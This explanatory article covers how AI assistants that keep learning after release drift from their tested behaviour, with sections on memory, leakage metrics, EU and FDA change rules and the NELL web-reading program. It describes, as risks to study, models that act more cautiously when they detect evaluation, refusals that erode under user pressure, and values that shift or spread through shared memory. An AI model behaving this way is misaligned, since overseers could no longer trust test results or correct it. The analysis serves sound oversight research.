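# Controlling behavioural drift in AI assistants that keep learning after release

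## What it means for a released assistant to keep learning

Continual learning means using new experience to change an AI system's behaviour after its release, without retraining it from scratch. AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine those probabilities.

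An assistant that keeps learning can take in a new regulation, a user's preferences or a correction to an old mistake. Its behaviour can also shift in ways that its makers never tested. Drift is a lasting change in behaviour that nobody intended or approved, so even a large change is not drift if the makers of the update wanted it.

### Training first, release afterwards

Developers normally finish training a model before the public uses it. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides this training into three stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next word well across books, websites and academic papers. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good answers, so that it follows requests instead of merely continuing text. In the alignment stage, developers use people's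 judgements of the model's answers, often through reinforcement learning. A scoring rule rewards some answers and penalises others, and training makes the rewarded kind more probable. This last stage produces many of an assistant's refusals and much of its manner.

The weights stop changing after training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The tests depend on the freeze because it ensures that the public gets the same model the evaluators examined. Companies do replace their models, and may use feedback from the public to train the next one, but they train it separately and test it before release.

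In the other arrangement, the system changes while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months after release, its weights differ from the ones evaluators tested, though nobody decided to issue a new version.

Operators have good reasons to want an assistant to keep learning after release. Chen and colleagues point out that full retraining costs too much to repeat every time the facts change. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the routine with a frozen model: a user corrects the system, somebody patches the prompt and closes the ticket, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back.

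*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a system's answer to an input x as a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state (its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far). In a frozen system, z never changes, so a given question has the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when. In a learning system, z changes with experience, so two copies that were identical at release can diverge because they served different people.

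Pacchiardi and colleagues focus on systems that adapt continuously and on their own, setting aside one-off fine-tuning and new releases. The wider sense of continual learning also includes a single update that an operator trains and installs. It is useful to include such updates because most of the failures that Pacchiardi and colleagues fear from continuous learning already have counterparts in one-off training.

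### What an operator can change, and who can read it

Suppose a university runs an assistant for its students. Students who miss an exam through illness currently have three working days to submit a doctor's certificate. From next term, undergraduates will have five working days. The limit will stay at three for postgraduates and for certificates that excuse late coursework. The assistant needs to be updated with the new rule.

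One way to teach the assistant the rule is a weight update, which changes the model's numerical parameters rather than the text it reads when it answers. Staff might write a few hundred questions and answers about the rule and fine-tune all the weights on them. They might instead train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small add-on to a model whose own weights stay frozen. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 adds the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in those two tables. Although the adapter is small, it takes part in computing every answer, including answers unrelated to the rule, such as those about library fines.

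An engineer can list every number that a weight update changed, but the list does not show which answers will differ, so the university has to find out by asking the model questions. If staff kept a copy of the earlier weights, they can restore that version after finding harm. This is called a rollback, and it loses whatever the model has learned since. If the update is stored in an adapter, they need only detach it. Removing one bad lesson and keeping the rest is much harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares it to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably.

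The university can also leave the weights unchanged and give the assistant new text to work from. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. When the regulations change, staff only have to replace the old page with the new one. Persistent memory is similar, except that the assistant writes the text itself, storing notes in one session and reading them in later ones. If a student mentions in May that she is a postgraduate, the assistant can use its note in June to give her the right deadline.

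In both cases, what changes is a store of text, and anyone with access can read it and correct or delete entries. However, information copied from a source can remain after the source is deleted. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories Claude made from it; the user has to delete those separately. Similarly, a note that certificates are due within three days could remain after the page it came from is gone.

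An assistant's behaviour can also change through its standing instructions, the text that its operator places ahead of every conversation. Assistants that act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, also load skills (saved files of instructions for one type of task) and call tools (programs such as a calendar or a database of marks). People can write these files, and so can some agents. Staff who have the files can read them as text or code, and can undo a change by restoring the previous version. But reading an instruction does not show how widely it will affect the assistant's answers. For example, "Be generous about deadlines" could alter answers about coursework, fees and library loans.

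Changes of this kind differ from those within a single long conversation. The conversation so far sits in the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. If a student types the new rule into the chat, the model's answers will probably fit it until the chat ends. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as the lowest level of continual learning and note that, even at this level, refusals can weaken over many turns. But the next conversation starts afresh, so the change does not last and is not drift.

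The boundary can become unclear when a task no longer fits in the context window. Many agents then write a summary and continue from it, which developers call compaction. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats these summaries as functionally the same as memories. However, a summary becomes persistent memory only if the agent saves it for later sessions instead of discarding it when the task ends.

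### Which answers should change

Say the university chooses a weight update. The model now in service is the incumbent, and the updated version that staff propose to put in its place is the candidate. Before training, staff write down the declared scope, the set of inputs on which the update should change answers: undergraduates' questions about certificates for missed examinations. To the plain question about the deadline the candidate must answer five working days. It must also handle questions that never quote the rule, such as whether an undergraduate who missed Monday's examination can still hand in a certificate on Friday. (Under the old rule she could not.)

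Nothing outside the declared scope should change. Postgraduates still have three days, and so does anyone with late coursework. A careless update could easily get these cases wrong, because the questions are similar and every new training example gives the answer as five days. The assistant should also still refuse to disclose another student's marks or write somebody's take-home examination, and it should be as polite as before.

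Leakage is the share of inputs outside the declared scope on which the candidate decides differently from the incumbent. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) defines the term this way and counts improvements as leakage too, because the measure covers where an update acted, not whether it helped. A negative flip is an input that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong.

An assistant's decisions can change more than its overall accuracy does. Suppose its decisions change on 30 of 1,000 questions outside the scope, which is a leakage of 3%. If 12 of the 30 go from right to wrong (negative flips), 10 from wrong to right and 8 from one wrong answer to another, overall accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points, and someone who looked at accuracy alone would hardly notice the change.

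To catch such changes before students do, the university can keep a regression suite, a fixed set of test inputs that it runs on every candidate to check whether the update damaged existing behaviour. If a candidate must pass the suite before release, the suite acts as a gate, meaning a check that a new claim, memory or update must pass before it takes effect. Gates can also check text, so when a student tells the assistant that the limit is now ten days, a gate might compare the claim with the regulations before the assistant stores it. Staff can also try to prevent damage during training by anchoring, which means training the candidate to reproduce the incumbent's answer probabilities on ordinary prompts while it learns the new rule.

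Some answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. Assistants usually pick their words partly at random, so the wording of a greeting or the order of two equally suitable courses varies from one run to the next. Some variation remains even with that randomness switched off, because servers process requests in batches and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When two answers are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one the assistant gives.

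The numerical floor is the share of answers that change when an operator reruns the same model under different batching, without updating it. Usama and Qadir found that re-batching alone changed the substance of 11 to 21% of open-ended chat responses. If 15% of the university's chat answers changed after an update, staff could not tell from that figure alone whether the update was responsible.

Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability that don't change the answer. To capture these, researchers use KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one model's probability distribution over answers is from another's. They divide each possible answer's probability under the first model by its probability under the second, take the logarithm, and multiply by the probability under the first. The KL divergence is the sum of these results. With natural logarithms,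 the unit is the nat.

Take a yes-or-no question: does late coursework need a doctor's certificate? The incumbent gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the candidate gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats.

Identical distributions would give a divergence of zero. The order of the distributions also matters, and starting from the candidate instead of the incumbent gives 0.311. "Yes" remains the more likely answer in this example, so a count of changed decisions would not include it. On a close question, the more likely answer can change with very little divergence. If the incumbent's probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 and the candidate's are 0.48 and 0.52, the divergence is only about 0.003 nats.

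### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on one rule can disturb other answers because a language model uses the same weights to answer questions about examinations, coursework and conduct. For each training example, the procedure calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the error on that example, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If all the examples concern the new rule, nothing in the calculation protects answers about anything else. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that updates in general do more than add facts, because they disturb internal patterns that already encode earlier behaviour. When training on new tasks sharply reduces a model's performance on earlier ones, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

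Continued learning can change an assistant's refusals and manners, because developers train these into the same weights as everything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that no firewall separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable. A model can also lose its refusals by learning too well from its users. In one of the initiative's hypothetical scenarios, people object when an assistant refuses, most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons, and the model, which trains on user satisfaction, refuses less and less. In practice, training has changed manners by accident. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more inclined to mention goblins.

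Adding text to a memory or an instruction file does not change the weights, so it cannot cause forgetting in this sense, but it can still cause drift. A stored note that the examinations office tolerates late certificates, for example, could influence the assistant's answers for as long as the note remains. Yet if nothing were changed, the assistant would give every undergraduate the wrong deadline from the first day of term.

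### Assistants at the end of 2026

ChatGPT and Claude both keep persistent memory. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024. These were notes that ChatGPT wrote mostly when a user asked it to remember something. A year later, the company added a background process that goes through past chats and rewrites the stored memories without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, named after the process, gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore in July, which becomes a note that the user went. The company began to release a more capable version on 4 June 2026, the day Bonifacic reported it in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Users inspect and correct these memories through a summary.

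Anthropic extended Claude's memory to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Glennon in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. On 25 August it reorganised the memory into topics that users can open, edit or delete individually, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Memory is now on by default in plans for individuals. In plans for organisations, account owners can switch memory off for everyone but cannot view or edit a member's individual memories. The audit log does not record members' edits, though data exports include the memory entries. A university on such a plan would find it much harder to check what the assistant has noted about each student than to check its own page of regulations.

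Saving memories or written rules does not alter a model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults, and compares it to the notes that the hero of the film *Memento* relies on because he cannot form new memories. *How we teach AI models* says that conversations do not update current models in real time, so anyone who wants a lesson to last has to write it down, typically as a rule or a skill.

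In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that the most capable AI models were not yet learning continually, at scale, by updating their weights. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has since published about memory contradicts this for ChatGPT or Claude. But the judgement no longer holds for the whole industry. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its Composer model on live user interactions and can ship a new version every five hours.

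Businesses can now use their own data to apply reinforcement learning to supported models on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running AI applications, and each improved version becomes the baseline for the next, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* on 17 November. An organisation like the university can therefore keep training its own version of a model, even if the model's developer keeps the public version frozen.

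## Which changes should be checked first: arguments and legal rules

An operator has to decide which changes deserve the most careful check. If the university put every change to its assistant through the same check, a student who wants shorter answers would have to wait for the examinations office, and staff who spend the day approving such notes would have less attention left for a change that makes the assistant disclose somebody's marks. What a change alters is a better guide than its size or where it is stored. Size is a poor guide because one line in an instruction file can affect every conversation. Where the change is stored helps a little more, since staff can read a note and cannot read a weight update, but a false deadline harms a student equally in either form.

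### Sorting changes by what they alter

Stephanie Chan's February 2026 slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning*, use the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web. Beliefs at the edge are closest to experience, and new evidence changes them easily. Beliefs near the centre, such as the rules of logic and fundamental values, have much more support, and people hold them more firmly. Chan asks whether neural networks could have a sharper division between centre and edge, and how developers would ensure that the right beliefs ended up at the centre. For the university's assistant, a deadline belongs at the edge and the refusal to disclose another student's marks belongs near the centre.

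It also helps to separate what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities), because the two need different tests. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) writes that learning after release might give a model a new capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack. It might also change the model's propensities without adding a new skill, for example by bringing back a bias that the developer had trained out. Evaluators have to push a model to do its best to find its capabilities, but they can see its propensities in how it behaves without that pressure.

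Changes at the edge can also do harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that misleading content in a system's memory may later return as if it were legitimate knowledge, without triggering filters. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) deals with slower effects and proposes that evaluators check whether a system grows more certain about something unresolved, reuses a guess about a person's vulnerability outside its original context, or keeps leaving out relevant alternatives. For example, if a student once mentions that exams make her anxious, the assistant might soften its answer months later when she asks whether she has missed a deadline.

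| What changes | What could go wrong | Who could approve it | Published case for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new fact | An invented deadline enters memory and returns as established knowledge | Whoever keeps the official record | Partial: *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes the risk and calls for tests of whole histories |
| A corrected fact | The old version survives in another note, or a false "correction" replaces a true answer | The same record keeper, quickly | None; synthesis |
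| A rule or policy | The rule spreads beyond its declared scope, for example to postgraduates | The office that issues the rule | None for assistants; synthesis, by analogy with product law |
| A user's preference | A passing remark becomes a lasting assumption, or affects other users | The user, for that user's own conversations | Partial: *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* favours testing histories over approving each note |
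| Tone | Reassurance turns into agreement with whatever the user believes | The user for one account, the operator for all | Partial: the same argument |
| Willingness to refuse | The assistant gives way to anyone who objects | The developer's safety staff | Yes: Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| A dangerous capability | The model picks up a skill that nobody tested | The developer, after tests by outside evaluators | Yes: Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for monitoring |
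| A goal or value | The assistant does its usual work for a new reason, and tests of single answers miss it | The developer's leadership, on the record | Partial: Chan asks for core beliefs that learning cannot change |

The eight-way sorting and the whole approval column are the author's synthesis. Under this sorting, changes to refusals, dangerous capabilities and values should need the strictest approval. A preference about length or layout hardly needs approval if it applies only to the user who expressed it.

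Many changes fit more than one row. "Be generous about deadlines" alters both tone and policy, and the operator should classify it under whichever is more serious. A harder problem is that a label describes only the intended change, so it leaves out drift, which is unintended by definition. A weight update that teaches one new fact may also weaken refusals, so it makes sense to test refusals after every weight update, however harmless its label.

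If a model learns through ordinary use, the person whose use changes it will often be the wrong person to approve the change. Wilf-Townsend gives an example from insurance. A developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the tool for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may know least about how to detect or prevent it.

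### Why a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation goes out of date once the system learns. Evaluators test model M and write a report, but if M learns from its users, those users soon have M′, then M″, and the report accurately describes a model that nobody uses any more.

The initiative's hypothetical coding assistant passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. Security researchers then discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns how to exploit them. This capability drift makes the earlier test of its abilities outdated, though nobody tried to teach it anything dangerous. Refusal erosion, in which users' objections gradually teach the model to refuse less, also makes the malware result outdated without any attacker being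 involved.

Retesting can fail as a remedy because the model can learn from the test itself. The initiative describes a hypothetical model that learns to recognise formal questions and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously when it meets them. Even a new test result would then be misleading.

Testing every update in full can also take too much work. Chan points out that model cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results and limits, are designed for models that don't change after release, as are the benchmarks and adversarial testing behind them. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, too many for any evaluator to test in full.

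Chan extends the argument to the alignment stage of training, which Chan argues is too large and expensive for developers to do repeatedly. This is too strong as a general claim, since Cursor already repeats reinforcement learning on its Composer model. But it is much easier to record whether a programmer kept a suggested edit than to obtain a considered judgement about whether the model should have refused.

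Under the expiry argument, an old result no longer guarantees anything about the current model, but the model might still pass the same test. A coding assistant that has learned one company's naming conventions may refuse to write malware exactly as before. The initiative refers to an evaluation's half-life but gives no figure, and the rate surely depends on what the system learns and how. Chan's own slides contain evidence on both sides. Chan describes forgetting as less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and developers can use small adapters or mix in old training data, but also cites a finding that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training.

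The initiative limits its argument to weight updates because an operator can delete harmful text. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* also covers memory settings and instructions, which can change what a fixed model does from one session to the next, and says evaluators should therefore test the configuration that people actually use. These positions are compatible, since even if staff could easily delete an assistant's notes, a test with an empty memory reveals little about an assistant with six months of them.

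The same problem is worse for robots that direct their own learning. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) observes that such a robot partly chooses which tasks to attempt, and therefore what it learns from. A fixed test measures its performance at one moment and reveals little about how it will adapt. The paper therefore argues that evaluators should measure how the robot changes over time, including whether it remains physically safe.

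### Four proposals for keeping approval up to date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers four responses, none of which it considers fully developed.

Drift bounds would require a released model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that went beyond this limit would have to be evaluated again. Suppose the limit applies to the average KL divergence over a test set of 10,000 prompts, 10 of which ask for malware. The tested version refuses each of those 10 with probability 0.99 and the updated version with probability 0.05, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence is about 2.9 nats on each malware prompt, but only about 0.003 when averaged over the whole set. A limit on the average would let the updated version through, so refusals need a separate limit.

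Update logs would record what a model learned from its users. After an incident, investigators could use them to work out whether the original training or a later lesson caused it. But the logs would not record how each lesson affected the model's other answers.

The initiative also proposes compartmentalisation, in which developers separate the components that produce safe behaviour from those that learn. Current models have no such division. Chan asks whether existing continual learning methods could create one, but also cites work suggesting that a model's skills depend on a broad shared foundation, which would make any single skill hard to isolate.

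Continuous certification would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring and let regulators observe the model's behaviour in real time. They would need continuing access to the weights and to the data the model learns from. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual users' versions could raise real privacy concerns. For example, an inspector who wanted to know what the university's assistant had learned would be reading about students' illnesses.

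Tests that need fewer resources might make any of these more practical. The initiative hopes that researchers will identify the internal features that produce refusals, so that a program could check whether those features survive each update. Today's methods for finding such features rely on the model staying fixed. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same under changes that should not matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws both day and night, even after the laws change. Likewise, the university could check that polite and abrupt versions of a question get the same deadline, and keep using that test when the deadline moves from three days to five. As of Chan's talk, nobody had applied these methods to continual learning.

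### Bounded and legible updates

In 2026, AI safety researchers put forward a second argument, based on two properties of an update. An update is bounded if it cannot move the system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and legible if people can read what the system has learned. Both are matters of degree. A short file of notes that staff can edit is fairly bounded and quite legible. An adapter that trains on every conversation is neither bounded nor legible. Limiting how far it may move the model's answers makes it bounded, but people still cannot read what it has learned.

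An operator can notice a worrying conclusion and remove the memories that led to it if the system's updates are bounded and legible. If updates are unbounded and opaque, a change in the system's values could go unnoticed until it affected its behaviour. The researchers describe three ways values might change.

The most ordinary problem is that developers no longer choose the training material after release. Before release, they can remove exercises that reward bad conduct, but a released system that keeps learning trains on whatever job it has, and that job may reward the wrong things. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales can become better at manipulating others. If a university rewarded its assistant for closing queries quickly, the assistant might learn to discourage complicated ones.

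Reflection could also change an assistant's values. An assistant on a long task has to ask whether each step is worth taking, and this habit might extend to questioning its overall aims. It could then come to treat its values as special cases of a simpler, broader principle, a process researchers call value systematisation. For example, a person who starts from common-sense morality may become a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on total well-being. The result might be a welcome concern for animals, or an extreme view that killing everyone is justified because it would end all suffering. A model with memory can build on such conclusions instead of losing them when the conversation ends.

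The remaining route is shared memory. Several agents working on one project can already read the same file of instructions, so what one writes can influence the rest. Some values, such as a desire for long-term influence, may spread especially well this way because they give an agent a reason to pass them on to later agents.

Developers can leave hazardous information out of a model's training data, but a model that learns after release may come across it anyway and gain dangerous capabilities. A malicious user could also supply the information piece by piece, which is harder to catch than a complete training file that passes through a filter.

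### Forecasts, readable memory and the cost of waiting

Much of this is prediction. Wilf-Townsend concedes that continual learning may never arrive in the form he discusses, or may prove benign. The argument about reflection is especially uncertain. An assistant might think hard about how to do its job without ever considering why it does it, or its original training might be good enough that it finds nothing to revise. The researchers who make this argument accept that others disagree, and they propose experiments to test it. The first route is better supported because it requires only a badly chosen reward.

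Readable memory also has weaknesses as a protection. If everything an agent has learned sits in text files, someone can reproduce its personality elsewhere by copying the files, without stealing any weights. Bad values can therefore spread more easily through text than through a weight update. Readable memory also helps only if somebody reads it. In Claude's plans for organisations, account owners cannot view a member's individual memories, so a readable note may never reach anyone in a position to judge it.

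Strict gates delay corrections, and the assistant keeps making its old mistakes in the meantime. If the university's gate took two weeks to approve the new deadline, undergraduates would get the wrong one for two weeks. Companies with careful gates could also come under pressure to loosen them if opaque, unbounded systems turned out to be much more capable and somebody released one openly. Both problems are reasons to match the strictness of the gate to the kind of change. A correction that staff can check against a published page should pass within minutes, while a change that makes the assistant more willing to disclose marks can wait.

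### What the EU AI Act treats as a new system

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule for high-risk systems that change after release. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must use a procedure called a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new assessment after any such modification, even if the same organisation keeps using the system. It exempts changes in a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them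 in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* page explains this exemption on the grounds that a system does not become a new one by automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, so long as the assessment covered those adaptations.

Under Article 15(4), providers of learning systems must also eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. For example, an assistant might store its own wrong answer and later read it back as evidence. The duty sets no numerical limit on this risk. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, partly to deal with risks from continued learning, as the European Commission's *Recital 155* page explains.

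Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The definitions in Article 3 have applied since February 2025. Article 43 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, but there is little to assess until the requirements take effect.

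High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason not to update an old system, even when an update would improve it.

Providers will often find it hard to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, gives the example of a retailer with a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, this is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether it is one when the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups, or when staff lower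 the cut-off for the shortlist without changing the model. The answer depends heavily on what the provider wrote in the initial assessment. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to write this assessment, so a provider could avoid later ones by declaring a wide range of changes at the start.

Another of its cases is more troubling, because the provider does nothing wrong. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to detect deterioration afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds depend on the first system's scores. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may miss patients it would previously have flagged, even though the update followed the plan and nobody changed the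 second system.

General-purpose assistants fit the scheme badly because they usually have no initial conformity assessment, and so no assessed baseline to compare an update with. In one of CERRE's uncertain cases, university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers but mark the students' work by hand, and it is unclear whether this makes the assistant high-risk. An assistant that only explained deadlines would be even further from the uses the Act lists.

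### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks for a more specific declaration. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each. According to FDA slides, the legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022.

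FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe each planned change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. The agency wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, all within the device's existing intended use. It will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for those updates. It also asks whether there will be criteria for a rollback. The guidance is not binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the agency published a new final version in August 2025, again with example scenarios.

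One of the 2024 scenarios involves software that monitors the vital signs of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the original detected 95% and the margin were two percentage points, the manufacturer would have to show statistically that the retrained model's sensitivity was not below 93%. In the permitted case, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer can install the update, revise the labelling and inform users.

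In the case that the plan does not permit, the manufacturer retrains the model, and its sensitivity and false-alarm figures stay the same. But the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan did not cover prediction or any way of testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. A regression suite that measured only the two original figures would have found no difference. The process works here because the manufacturer noticed the new ability and wanted to claim it. A developer may have no such reason to check whether an assistant has become better at exploiting security flaws.

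A change that the manufacturer's plan allows can also require a new submission if the method of testing it departs from the plan. In one scenario, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes an allowed change, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

The patient-monitor plan also contains a safeguard that an operator of an assistant could copy. It compares each retrained model with the original device, not with the latest version. Suppose five updates in a row each lower sensitivity by one percentage point. Each would pass a two-point margin measured against its predecessor, even though the device would lose five points in total. The third update would fail if the margin were measured against the original.

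Both the EU and the FDA rules depend on a developer being able to show that an update stayed within its declaration. This is realistic for the patient monitor, which has one kind of input and a few figures to measure. An assistant accepts any text a user types. The university can declare its scope in one line, but to show that nothing outside it changed, it has to estimate leakage from a sample. If an update had altered 0.3% of the answers outside the scope, a random sample of 1,000 of those answers would include no altered ones about one time in twenty. At 100,000 questions a day, that would be about 300 altered answers a day. Researchers have started to measure leakage directly and to look for mathematical certificates that limit it, but neither the EU nor the FDA rules specify how much leakage is allowed in an assistant.

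## What happened in systems that learned from the public

Five systems, dating from 2010 to 2026, have left public records of how they changed after release. One stored facts from web pages, one chatted with strangers on Twitter, and two trained partly on their users' reactions. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4, gave different answers after its updates in spring 2023, but outsiders could not tell what had gone into those updates, so its record does not show whether the public's input caused the change.

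### NELL and the cookies

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started running NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program that read the web around the clock. Unlike a language model, NELL stored each fact as a separate entry that people could read, much as an assistant with persistent memory stores notes. It started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010, *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*).

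Four components proposed new facts. One learned which phrases tend to surround members of a category, for example that whatever follows "mayor of" is probably a city. Another searched lists and tables on web pages, a third looked at the form of the words, and the last inferred new facts from stored ones. A separate program accepted a proposal if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The team called accepted facts "beliefs", and the components used the enlarged set to retrain themselves.

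The phrase component calculated probabilities as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted phrases a candidate had appeared in. Three phrases gave 0.875 and four gave 0.9375, so four were enough to pass the gate without support from any other component. The formula treats each phrase as independent evidence, which is a mistake if several come from the same earlier error.

"Cookies" was a correct entry under baked goods. But web pages also say that cookies are enabled in a browser, so the phrase component learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good. That phrase turned up "persistent cookies", small files that websites leave on a computer. The component that looked at word forms gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so two components now agreed and the gate accepted persistent cookies as a baked good. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* gives the entry as "internet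 cookies" and describes a domino effect of further mistakes in the category. Researchers use the term semantic drift for this process, in which a wrong entry teaches the program a bad pattern that brings in more wrong entries.

After 67 days NELL held 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked a random 100 from each third of the run and found that 90% of the beliefs added in the first third were correct, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. The overall figure is 74%, weighted by the number of beliefs added in each third. Estimates from samples of 100 can be off by up to about ten percentage points, far less than the fall of 33. Carlson and colleagues say accuracy fell because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led to more mistakes, but they do not estimate how much each contributed.

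Accuracy hardly fell in some categories. In samples of 25, every record label was correct in all three periods. Accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, because casino spam filled the category with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL added 2,472 supposed card games in the last period, more than twice as many as in the first two periods combined.

The designers expected drift and built in constraints to limit it. They specified which kinds of thing each relation can connect and which categories exclude each other, so that NELL could not file a known city under emotions. These constraints, which the team called coupling, work only where somebody has supplied a rival category. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL was right more than 95% of the time about rivers but less than half the time about machine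 learning authors. Many of the people it wrongly listed as machine learning authors were computer scientists from other fields, for whom it had no category.

NELL had no rollback in 2010 and never dropped a belief once the gate had accepted it. People reviewed only the inference rules that NELL proposed, which took a few minutes, and approved 92% of them. After noticing the cookies, the team began spending a few minutes every two weeks finding and correcting errors. Later versions could delete beliefs. Over NELL's first 802 rounds of learning, people supplied 85,088 corrections, nearly all marking a belief as wrong. At first these came mainly from project staff, and later mostly from visitors to NELL's website and its Twitter followers.

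Mitchell and colleagues tested 12 versions of NELL from 2010 to 2016 and found that its most confident predictions had become more accurate, even as people corrected it less often. (They scored ranked predictions, so their results are not comparable with the 2010 percentages.) Some errors persisted. For example, NELL had learned to classify phrases ending in "layer" as positions in a sports team, perhaps because "player" ends that way, and so it accepted "cloud layer" as one.

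Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this that a program learning on its own can check whether its beliefs agree with one another, but that agreement does not make them true. NELL's components agreed about the cookies because both had learned from the same entry. An assistant that checks a new note against its older notes could go wrong in the same way.

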